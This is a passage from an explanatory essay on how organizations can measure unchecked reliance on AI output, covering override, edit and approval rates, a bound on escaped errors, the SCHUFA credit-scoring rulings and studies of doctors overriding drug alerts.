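# Measuring How Far Organizations Rely on Unchecked AI Output

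## What unchecked reliance on AI output is

Unchecked reliance on AI output means using something an AI system has produced, such as a letter, a piece of code or a recommended decision, without a check that could catch a serious error. It occurs in organizations with no review step and in many that have one. A caseworker who approves forty AI-drafted letters in one morning has formally reviewed them all, but the approval log doesn't show whether she would have noticed a wrong one. Researchers and managers have to infer how common such reliance is from approvals, edits, review times and audit results.

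The natural unit to count is the item, a piece of AI output that someone can use or reject. A check is an examination of an item that could have led to its correction or rejection. An examination that could not have had either result is not a check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring combined with the power to intervene. In its account, error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer is able to identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A reviewer who sees a draft letter but not the claim file behind it cannot detect a wrong sum, however carefully she reads. A reviewer who has the file but no authority to change the letter can detect the error but not correct it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they give people responsibility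 without the means to prevent harm. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor of the EU's own institutions, also cautions that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcomes.

### Using, relying, relying unchecked, depending

When people say that an organization "relies on AI", they may mean any of four things. The loosest is use, which means that staff have an AI system produce items and look at them in the course of their work. Reliance begins when someone acts on an item, for example by sending a letter the AI drafted or letting a decision it recommended stand. Reliance is unchecked if no check capable of catching a serious error came before that action. Dependence is how much the organization's work as a whole would suffer without the AI.

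An organization can use AI output without relying on it, check the output it relies on, or rely on unchecked output without depending heavily on the tool. Suppose a tax adviser works out a client's position, asks a chatbot for its view out of curiosity, and files what she had already written. She has used AI output but has not relied on it, even if the two answers match. A lawyer takes a list of precedents from an AI system and looks up every one in the court's database before citing it. He relies on the list, since he would not have found those cases otherwise, but he has checked it. An office circulates AI-made meeting summaries that nobody compares with a recording or their own notes. That is unchecked reliance, but if the tool disappeared, somebody would take minutes again and the office would lose perhaps half an hour a week.

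The four need not occur in order, though. A translation agency may compare every machine-translated sentence with the original and still be unable to meet its deadlines without the machine, because it let half its translators go. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgment about a particular output, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. They hold that the two can reinforce each other and that each can arise alone.

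Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is an action that an observer can in principle see. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. Conversely, someone who trusts an adviser in general may turn down a particular recommendation. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-rated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of .425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. How staff feel about a system is therefore a fairly weak guide to what they do with its output.

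### Why anyone measures it

The most obvious problem with unchecked reliance is that errors pass into decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up, and developers who deploy AI-generated code with security holes in it. In both situations, a skilled person could have caught the error before the output was used.

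How often this happens is much less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models labeled it as a case of people relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The yearly number of such incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. But an incident can enter the database only after someone notices it, and people who don't check AI output are less likely to notice its failures. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of harm, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid ways to measure overreliance.

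Unchecked reliance can also weaken an organization's control over an AI system. An organization that deliberately gives a system authority normally records this, either as a formal delegation (a recorded decision that the system may decide or act) or as a credential grant (a recorded technical permission to reach data or take actions). Reliance that grows through habit leaves no such record. Reviewers read a little less each month, the department stops teaching new staff to draft from scratch, and managers tighten deadlines to match the speed of the drafts. Two years later, the organization may find it very hard to switch the system off or even correct it, although nobody decided that this should happen. Ibrahim and colleagues list a version of this among the long-term risks in healthcare, where medical departments could rebuild their workflows around AI and reduce human oversight in the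 process. They give no data on how many departments have done so.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the problem could grow as AI systems improve, because the errors of a more capable system are more convincing and therefore harder to spot. This is an argument rather than a finding, but simple arithmetic lends it some support. If errors fall from one in 25 items to one in a thousand, a reviewer who used to get regular practice at finding them gets almost none and has little reason to keep looking.

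### When leaving output unchecked is reasonable

Unchecked reliance can still be reasonable, because checking takes time and some items are not worth checking. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) gives the example of a task on which people are right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should clearly follow the system. Schemmer and colleagues add that looking at each item is worthwhile when errors are systematic, because a reviewer can learn to recognise them. If errors are random, with no pattern that anyone could identify, the best policy is to follow either the person or the system, whichever does better on average.

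The effort needed to check AI output also varies enormously between tasks. In Fok's example of a maze, if the AI system reports only that a path to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to verify the claim, but if it draws the path, they can check it at a glance. In office work, a draft letter that quotes the policy clause it applies is quick to verify, while a fraud score with no explanation may be impossible to verify without redoing the investigation.

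*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, and take more care over an email to their boss than over labelling the mood of a tweet. An unchecked error in a draft agenda can be corrected at the start of the meeting, but an unchecked instruction to delete customer records may be impossible to undo. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on how often the AI errs, how much harm a missed error does, and how long a good check takes.

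All these defences of not checking depend on a decent estimate of how reliable the AI is on current items, and organizations usually get that estimate by checking some of those items. An organization that checks nothing may be making the right choice, but it can't easily tell whether it is.

### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

In the most common usage among researchers, a person over-relies on AI by accepting incorrect advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view.

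Schemmer and colleagues object that this scoring cannot distinguish people who judged the advice well from people who already agreed with the AI. They instead have participants answer, see the advice, and then revise their answer if they wish. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and compute two shares: how often people who were right at first keep their answer against wrong advice, and how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice. They tried this with 200 participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In the group that received advice without explanations, people kept a correct answer in 72% of cases but switched to correct advice in only 30%, so under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance.

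That result can't safely be applied to offices. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, far more often than an organization would tolerate in a working tool, and recruited participants through an online platform. Such participants are typical of the field. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The method also needs a first answer from the human, and someone who opens a finished AI draft usually hasn't formed one.

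Fok has a more basic objection to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI recommends the same decision on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice would count as appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok therefore prefers to judge the strategy. Reliance is appropriate if the person defers to the AI when it is *expected* to outperform them, and not otherwise.

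Unchecked reliance differs from overreliance in either sense because it describes whether a capable check took place, not whether one was worth having. A clerk who sends a sound letter unread has relied on it unchecked, even though no harm resulted. A reviewer who compares a letter with the file and misses a mistake she had every chance to see has over-relied by the outcome standard, but her reliance was not unchecked. The distinction is useful because an organization can find out whether capable checks took place before it knows which items were wrong, but it can't identify overreliance by outcome until someone establishes the right answers.

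### Construct validity

Any indicator of unchecked reliance raises the question of construct validity, which is the extent to which an indicator measures what people take it to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the article that developed the idea, uses hunger as one of its examples. A researcher cannot observe an animal's hunger directly and may instead record the hours since its last feeding. That figure is exact and easy to collect. But if hunger means the body's need for food, an animal that spent those hours running is hungrier than one that slept through them, so it would be a mistake to read the number of hours as a measure of hunger.

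Likewise, an approval log records exactly who clicked what and when, but any check took place largely in the reviewer's head. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) make a more general point about computer systems, that inferring an unobservable quality from observable ones requires assumptions, and any of these can make the measure differ from the quality.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that several indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias or a measurement convention, so their agreement is evidence only if there is an independent explanation of why each one measures the intended property. For example, if everyone in an office knows that management wants careful review, survey answers, sign-off notes and logged review times may all look excellent for that reason alone.

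### The notation, and an invented claims department

Four quantities can describe most of what happens between an AI system and its reviewers. They are easiest to see in an example. The claims department below and its figures are invented.

An insurer's AI system drafts 10,000 claim decisions a month, and 4% of them contain an error that matters, such as refusing a claim that the policy covers. Twelve reviewers each have two hours a day for review, 20 days a month. That gives them 480 hours a month in total, or a little under three minutes per draft if they spread the time evenly.

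| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q | error rate | share of AI items that contain an error that matters |
| s | catch rate | share of erroneous items that reviewers correct or reject |
| f | false override rate | share of sound items that reviewers change or reject |
| O | override rate | share of all items that reviewers reject or replace |

With q at 4%, the department receives 400 erroneous drafts and 9,600 sound ones each month. How many of the 400 do harm depends on s. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% of cases with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. If the claims reviewers also overrode 40% of the erroneous drafts, they would stop 160 wrong decisions and let 240 through. Those 240 are escaped errors, meaning errors in AI items that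 pass review and go into use.

The catch rate alone doesn't measure how good a review is, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would score 100%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that scores an observer on hits and false alarms together. Here s is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If the reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the sound drafts (f = 1%), they add 96 needless overrides to the 160 justified ones. The department's software would then record 256 overrides in 10,000 drafts, an O of 2.56%.

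Of the four figures, the software produces only the last without human help, and that figure combines good catches with false alarms in proportions that depend on q, s and f. To measure any of those three, someone has to establish which drafts were wrong.

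## Why dependence is harder to measure than permissions

An organization can list what its AI systems are allowed to do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose such a list for companies that develop AI. For each significant action, such as changing production code or opening sensitive data, the company would record whether an AI system may take it and what human approval it needs first. They expect this to be fairly easy, because a company that uses AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in software themselves) must already set their permissions and would only need to document them.

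An organization can list the permissions it has given an AI, because someone made each formal delegation or credential grant on a particular day, with a particular scope, and someone can withdraw it. It cannot list its dependence in the same way, because dependence is a habit spread over many people. Measuring that dependence also means estimating how much worse the work would go without the AI, which is a counterfactual.

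| | Formal delegation | Credential grant | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the date of the decision | the date of issue | gradual, with no date |
| Author | the manager or board that signed it | the administrator who issued it | many people, mostly without intending it |
| Scope | in the text of the decision | in the system settings | unknown until someone estimates it |
| How to measure it | list the decisions | export the list of permissions | compare the work with and without the AI |
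| How to end it | revoke the decision | revoke the permission | rebuild staff, skills and time |

An estimate of dependence has to cover how much of the work relies on AI output and what people would do without it. Organizations tend to keep poor records of both, and equally poor records of whether anyone checks the output, which is a separate question.

### Why reliance leaves so few traces

Much of the work of checking AI output is mental, so system records can miss it. Suppose two grant officers each keep an AI-written assessment open for four minutes and then approve it. One compared the applicant's budget with the accounts, while the other read for tone and would have approved any budget. The system holds identical entries for both. Chan and colleagues also propose software that would monitor researchers' screens and sort their time into activities, including reviewing AI output. They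 acknowledge that it would miss mental effort, and probably any thinking done away from the computer.

AI output is often hard to find because people mix it with their own work and don't label it. Programmers have begun to develop ways of labelling AI-written code, but an ordinary office document usually carries only the name of the person who saved it. For example, a policy officer writing a 1,200-word briefing might ask a chatbot for an outline, paste in 300 words of its text, write 900 words herself and have the chatbot rephrase 500 of those. The AI's share of the text is 25% or 67%, depending on whether the rephrased words count. Neither figure includes the outline, which may have mattered most because it determined which options the briefing covers.

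A week later, a colleague copies two paragraphs of the briefing into a board paper, and by then nobody can tell that a chatbot was involved. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for the way a weakly supported output becomes a polished document that no longer shows any doubt. Without labels on AI output, error, catch and override rates are also hard to calculate, because each is a share of a total number of items that nobody knows.

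Some staff have reasons to hide their AI use. A translator who bills three hours for a text that took her forty minutes with an AI tool won't volunteer the fact. If her agency bans the tool, she may start using it on her own phone. The agency's network logs would then show a sharp fall in AI use, though her work hadn't changed. Even without a ban, Chan and colleagues suspect that researchers might understate AI's part in an important decision to protect their reputations. Anonymous surveys can recover some of this hidden use, but they have errors of their own.

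Reliance also grows without anyone deciding that it should. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a run of satisfactory results can raise people's reliance faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures are too rare to correct it. Their argument is conceptual and presents no new data. Suppose a reviewer opens the underlying file for 90% of drafts in January, and each month does so 5% less often than the month before. By the following January, she opens it for 49%. The figure never falls by more than five percentage points in a month, so there is no obvious moment for her manager to step in, and no single date when the office stops looking at the evidence for about half its drafts.

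A company's official process can stay the same when AI takes over part of the work. Its hiring manual may state that a recruiter screens every application, but in practice an AI system ranks the 400 applications for a post and the recruiter reads only the top 20. The other 380 applicants receive rejections that no human examined. An auditor who relied on the manual would find a person in charge of screening and no mention of AI. The recruiter is allowed to read all 400 applications, but that would take a week and she doesn't have the time. Kasneci and Kasneci call supervision without the practical capacity for independent judgment "fictional human oversight".

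Even a complete record of what people did would not show what they would have done without the AI. Suppose a social worker sees a recommendation to close a case and closes it. The AI made a large difference if she would otherwise have visited the family first, and none if she would have closed the case anyway. Experimenters can address this by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did. An office that did the same for every case would lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

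For the organization as a whole, the counterfactual is even vaguer. Without the AI, it might hire people, buy another tool or drop part of the work, and losing the AI for a day is very different from losing it for a year. Dependence therefore has no single value, so anyone measuring it has to specify what the organization would do instead and how long it would be without the AI.

The people best placed to measure dependence may prefer not to know how large it is. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies would collect most of the proposed data themselves and might understate how far they have automated their research, for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results. In an ordinary office, a department head who promised the board a 40% time saving has little to gain from an audit that might show half of it came from less careful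 reading. Commissioning an audit also creates a legal risk, because unfavourable findings can come up in a later lawsuit.

### The SCHUFA case

How strongly people draw on a computed result can decide a legal case. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, the agency told her the score it had calculated and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. With some exceptions, EU data protection law prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person if they rest solely on automated processing, and it gives people a right to information about the logic of such decisions. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

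In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. The judges reasoned that borrowers would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the agency that knew how the score was calculated would owe them no explanation and the bank generally couldn't give one. The ruling therefore depended on how banks use scores. On this point, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The judgment contains no figures to support that finding.

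A high refusal rate doesn't by itself show how much a score matters. A hypothetical bank might refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 950 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score changed 20 outcomes. If they would have refused only 300, it changed 670. In both cases, the bank refused "almost all" low scorers. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, an article on a legal website, the German court also observed that banks refused low scorers even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. That is better evidence because it bears on what the banks would have done without the score.

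Within two weeks of the judgment, Hoffmann (2023) remarked in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that it was still unclear when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could show this in practice. German courts have since disagreed about this. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed that lenders rely heavily on the score because they pay for it, and left it to SCHUFA to prove otherwise. SCHUFA replied that its contracts forbid customers to process the score further by automated means, but the judges were not persuaded. They thought it would be highly unusual in mass business for a lender to review a refusal individually after a bad score.

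Higher regional courts have wanted proof that the score determined the particular decision. PayTechLaw reports that they reject a general presumption that it did, partly because German law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets. In an appeal ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, the judges agreed with the lower court that the claimant had not named any specific decision in which a score was decisive.

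Neither the Bayreuth court nor the higher courts measured reliance directly. The Bayreuth judges inferred it from commercial habit, but a bank can pay for a score and still treat it as one factor among several. The judges accepted that this is so for large loans. The higher courts gave weight to the rules banks are supposed to follow, which are also weak evidence of what banks do. A borrower usually can't see how a bank reached its decision, and so far claimants have sued only SCHUFA, not the banks. In Bayreuth, SCHUFA said it didn't know about the refusals the claimant described. The judges observed that it had contracts with these lenders and could easily have asked them.

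### How well the contrast holds up

Permission records can mislead too. Chan and colleagues warn that documented permissions may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely or people may approve actions with little scrutiny. A list of permissions can also be too coarse to be useful, as when "may edit customer records" covers both correcting a postcode and cancelling a contract.

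Counts of credentials can overstate or understate what AI systems do. If an administrator forgets to close an account created for a three-month AI pilot, the count includes a permission that no system uses. The count misses an AI assistant that works through an employee's own login, because the access system records the assistant's actions as hers.

These errors are easier to correct than errors about dependence, though. Whether a system can delete a customer record has a definite answer, which a technician can find by trying the action on a test record. There is no such quick test of how badly a department would cope without its AI. Perfunctory approval is a different problem because an entry such as "may send payments after human approval" records that the software blocks the payment until someone clicks, and relies on the assumption that the person who clicks has checked it. The technician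 can confirm the block, but evidence of checking has the same difficulties as other evidence about reliance.

Reliance can sometimes be traced through existing records. Software teams usually keep a history of who proposed each change, who approved it, what reviewers wrote and when someone later repaired it. Chan and colleagues propose to build on this kind of record. For a random sample of AI-made outputs, a company would note what sort of human review each one had, which defects it contained, how severe they were, and whether anyone found them during review, before release or only afterwards. They expect this to work better for code than for scientific papers, where reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect and a mistake may surface long after publication. They caution that even for code, existing tests and reviews may catch human errors better than AI errors, so a low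 count of defects in AI-written code could partly reflect poor detection.

Unchecked reliance is easy to count when no person is involved. If an AI system sends appointment reminders directly to patients, and neither staff nor an automated test examines them first, every reminder is an unchecked item. The organization can measure this reliance almost completely from the formal delegation, the credential grant and the log of sent messages. Reliance is hardest to measure in the most common arrangement, where a person handles the AI's output before it is used and nobody records what that person does.

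### What an access inventory is good for

An access inventory lists the credentials that an organization's AI systems hold. Managers can use it to see roughly what those systems could do directly if something went wrong, which permissions to withdraw in an emergency, and which teams to question first. But they can learn little from it about how much the organization relies on each system.

An organization can depend more on a system that has less freedom to act. Suppose a housing association's inventory lists two systems. One sends rent reminders without anyone's approval, and the other drafts replies to tenants' letters, with staff approving each reply. The association could withdraw either system's credential in a minute. A clerk could replace the reminder system that same afternoon by sending the reminders from a template. But the correspondence team has shrunk from ten writers to six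 since the drafting tool arrived, and would fall behind within days without it.

The inventory also omits any AI that needs no credential from the association. Several caseworkers paste tenants' complaints into a public chatbot on their phones and copy its advice into their case notes. A manager who saw only the two entries would have no reason to ask them about the chatbot.

Usage logs make the inventory more informative, but they don't establish how much output went unchecked. Suppose they show that the association sent 1,800 reminders and 3,000 AI-drafted replies last month. If no person or automated check examined the reminders before they went out, all 1,800 were unchecked. The replies could add anywhere from zero to 3,000, depending on how the staff reviewed them. So between 37.5% and 100% of the 4,800 messages were unchecked, not counting the chatbot's. Narrowing that range requires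 finding out what the staff do with a draft before they approve it.

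## Override, edit and approval rates

The housing association's software probably records what staff do with each draft, such as sending it unchanged, editing it or discarding it. Override, edit and approval rates come from records like these. They take almost no work to produce, so they are often the first figures a manager sees. A 96% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether anyone is reading the drafts, because careful reviewers should also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is sound.

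### Computing the rates from a log

Each rate is a count of reviewers' actions divided by a count of items. Suppose the association's staff handled 3,000 AI-drafted replies last month. They sent 2,460 unchanged, edited 420, and replaced 120 with their own. The approval rate is then 82%, the edit rate 14% and the override rate 4%.

All three rates depend on how the log is set up. If the software counts an edited draft as accepted, the approval rate is 96% rather than 82%. If the AI also drafted 1,000 replies that staff never opened because they preferred to write their own, the override rate is 4% of the drafts they opened, or 28% of all 4,000 if unopened drafts count as overrides. When a clerk approves a letter and then phones the tenant to correct it, the log still shows an approval. A clerk who has the AI redo a draft four times may leave four overrides for a single letter. Comparing two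 departments therefore requires first checking whether their logs treat such cases alike.

The amount of editing is harder to define than the share of items edited. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The scribe's vendor calculated how much of each draft the physicians kept:

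share retained = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted ÷ words in the final note)

By this formula, a physician who deletes half of a 200-word draft has made 100 edits to a final note of 100 words. The share retained is zero, although every word left in the note came from the AI. If she instead adds 100 words, she has also made 100 edits, but the final note has 300 words and the share retained is 67%. Physicians who like short notes will therefore look like heavy editors.

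### The first answer that offices don't record

An office log usually lacks the person's unaided first answer, which researchers such as Schemmer and colleagues collect before they show the AI's advice and allow a revision. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, did the same with 249 participants who solved logic problems, and calculated two figures from the results:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions

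switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI ÷ decisions on which the person and the AI first disagreed

Suppose a benefits officer judges 100 applications by herself and then sees what the AI recommends. She had already reached the same answer on 70 of them. She switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 30, so her agreement fraction is 82% and her switch fraction is 40%.

Neither figure reflects who was right, so researchers also measure over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list formulas that divide both by the number of initial disagreements. Over-reliance counts right first answers that the person changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and under-reliance counts wrong final answers given despite right advice. Suppose the AI was right on 20 of the officer's 30 disagreements and she was right on the other 10. If she switched on eight of the 20 and four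 of the 10, her over-reliance is 4 ÷ 30, or 13%, and her under-reliance is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. This over-reliance measure is narrower than the traditional definition of over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, because it leaves out cases in which the person and the AI independently made the same mistake.

All of these measures except the agreement fraction require the officer's first answer, and the agreement fraction is the least informative about reliance. An ordinary log of her work would show 82 approvals and 18 overrides, but not that she would have reached 70 of the approved outcomes without the AI. A colleague who approved 82 recommendations without forming a view would produce the same log.

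Much of people's agreement with AI seems to be coincidence, in that they had already reached the same answer on their own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting fake videos. People and AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people took its advice in only 34% of these disagreements, and when it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. If nobody abandoned an answer that the AI shared, these estimates imply that people ended up agreeing with the AI in roughly 76% of all cases, but changed their minds to do so in only about 10%.

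Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a design with two or more steps. Offices rarely have time for this on every case, but they could do it for a random sample. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI always judge independently, with a second person deciding whenever they disagree. In all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. It would also give the organization a record of first answers. Both methods suit decisions with a few possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing a claim, much better than letters or reports.

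### One override rate, two very different departments

Even without first answers, it is possible to work out what an override rate consists of. Every override falls on either an erroneous item or a sound one. If the AI produces N items, qN of them are erroneous and reviewers override a share s of these, which gives qsN justified overrides. The other (1 − q)N items are sound and reviewers override a share f of them, which gives (1 − q)fN needless ones. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the override rate:

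O = q × s + (1 − q) × f

The formula works only if O counts the same actions as s and f. If a department's reviewers correct most errors by editing the draft, those corrections have to count as overrides, along with rejections.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has two departments, motor claims and home claims, and the AI drafts 10,000 decisions a month for each and gets 4% wrong in both.

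| | Motor claims | Home claims |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous drafts (q = 4%) | 400 | 400 |
| Catch rate (s) | 70% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 280 | 40 |
| False override rate (f) | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| Sound drafts overridden | 120 | 360 |
| All overrides | 400 | 400 |
| Override rate (O) | 4% | 4% |
| Errors that escape | 120 | 360 |

Both departments report an override rate of 4%, which happens to equal the AI's error rate. But home claims lets through three times as many wrong decisions as motor claims, and nine in ten of its overrides are needless. A manager therefore can't conclude from the matching rates that reviewers are finding about as many errors as the AI made. A reviewer who rejected every 25th draft without reading any of them would also have an override rate of 4%, and would let through about 384 errors.

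Knowing the error rate doesn't help much here. If q and O are both 4%, the catch rate could be anything from zero, if reviewers override 4.17% of sound drafts, to 100%, if they override none. The override rate is also far more sensitive to needless overrides than to good catches. At a 4% error rate, there are 24 sound drafts for every erroneous one, so a rise of one percentage point in f changes O as much as a rise of 24 points in s. This imbalance grows as the AI's error rate falls.

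Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose the override rate in motor claims falls from 4% to 2% over a year. Two different changes could produce the same log. The AI may now make half as many errors, while reviewers still catch 70% of them and reject only 0.6% of sound drafts, so 60 errors escape each month instead of 120. Or the AI may be no better, and reviewers may now catch 35% of errors and reject 0.625% of sound drafts, half their earlier rates, so 260 errors escape each month.

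### When a low override rate proves that errors escaped

The only valid inference about escaped errors from the override rate, O, is the minimum share of all items they make up. Reviewers can't catch more errors than they make overrides, so q × s can't exceed O. The share of items that are escaped errors is q − q × s, so if q is known and O is below it, that share is at least q − O and the catch rate is at most O ÷ q.

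The claims department in the first example had an error rate of 4% and an override rate of 2.56%. Even if every override had been justified, reviewers must have missed errors in at least 1.44% of drafts, or 144 a month, and can't have caught more than 64% of the errors. They actually missed 240 a month and caught 40%. The minimum of 144 was below the true number because 96 of the overrides were needless, but it couldn't have been above it.

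A low override rate is therefore a useful sign that errors may be escaping. A high rate does not show that few errors escaped, because once O reaches q, the bound is zero or less and any number of errors may have escaped. The override rate for home claims is at least this high.

The weak point is the need to know q, the share of the AI's items that were wrong before review, for the same kind of work and the same period as the override rate. Sampling error alone can easily wipe out the result. If specialists examine 500 randomly chosen drafts and find 20 errors, their estimate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. With an override rate of 2.56%, the lower end of that interval implies a minimum of only about four escaped errors in 10,000 drafts. If they examine 2,000 drafts and find 80 errors, the interval starts at about 3.2% and the minimum rises to roughly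 67.

The definition of an error also affects q. If specialists count every clumsy phrase as an error, q will be high, and reviewers will seem to have missed much that they had good reason to leave alone.

### An experiment with known answers

In an experiment, researchers know which advice was wrong, so they can separate overrides of wrong advice from overrides of correct advice. The 240 participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* saw an AI's verdict next to each used-car listing and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them.

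Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. In the notation used here, q was 25%, s was 39% (9.7 ÷ 25) and f was 28% (20.8 ÷ 75), so participants were only somewhat more likely to override the AI when it was wrong than when it was right. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

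The experiment also shows that people can override an AI often and still accept wrong advice. The override rate was 30.5%, above the AI's error rate of 25%, so the bound is uninformative here. Yet participants accepted wrong advice in 15.3% of all trials.

The researchers also varied how much participants could see. Those who saw only the AI's overall verdict overrode it in 35.1% of trials, caught 43.8% of its errors and were right 61.8% of the time. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with an explanation for each. They overrode the AI in 25.9% of trials and caught 35.4% of its errors, but they were right 66.9% of the time. Fewer overrides went with better decisions because these participants rejected less of the AI's correct advice. The differences between the groups in how often they accepted correct advice were too large to be due to chance,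 although the differences in how often they caught errors could be.

As with the hotel-review experiment, these numbers may not hold in an office, because the participants were not professionals, the AI was wrong unusually often, and nobody told the participants afterwards whether they had been right. The researchers also didn't record an unaided first answer, so it is impossible to tell how many participants who accepted a verdict had been persuaded by it.

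### Why doctors dismiss most drug alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with override rates than most AI users do. Their prescribing software alerts doctors to problems such as dangerous drug interactions, and a doctor overrides the alert by prescribing anyway. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than modern AI, but they raise the same problem of interpretation. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, gives average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

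An override rate of 90% doesn't prove that doctors ignore safety warnings, because many alerts concern risks that the doctor has already considered or that hardly matter for the patient. If 85% of alerts are of this kind, then q is 85% and even a perfectly careful doctor would override 85% of all alerts. In the studies in the review, experts re-examined the overrides, and the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A hospital could not have worked out where it fell in that range from its override rate alone.

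*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years, their software produced 24,849 drug interaction alerts after screening to minimize unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of them. The researchers examined eight randomly selected overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They considered 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to increased risks, such as sharp falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Telling the appropriate overrides from the others required a review of individual cases.

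A doctor who overrides an alert may still agree with it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital had overridden 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27.1%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did as they said, about 60% of these overrides were really acceptances, though a stated intention doesn't prove that they followed through. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a physician may also override an alert while prescribing and act on it later, for instance by stopping one of the drugs or ordering an electrocardiogram.

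Inattention raises the override rate in some tools and lowers it in others. A hurried doctor raises it by dismissing an alert, because that is the quickest way to finish the prescription, while a hurried clerk lowers it by approving the AI's draft. An organization needs to know which action takes the least effort before it can interpret an override rate.

### Edits to AI-drafted messages and notes

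Edits may be better evidence of checking than approvals, since a person who changes a text has presumably looked at it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the real-world pilots among them, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always needed to edit them.

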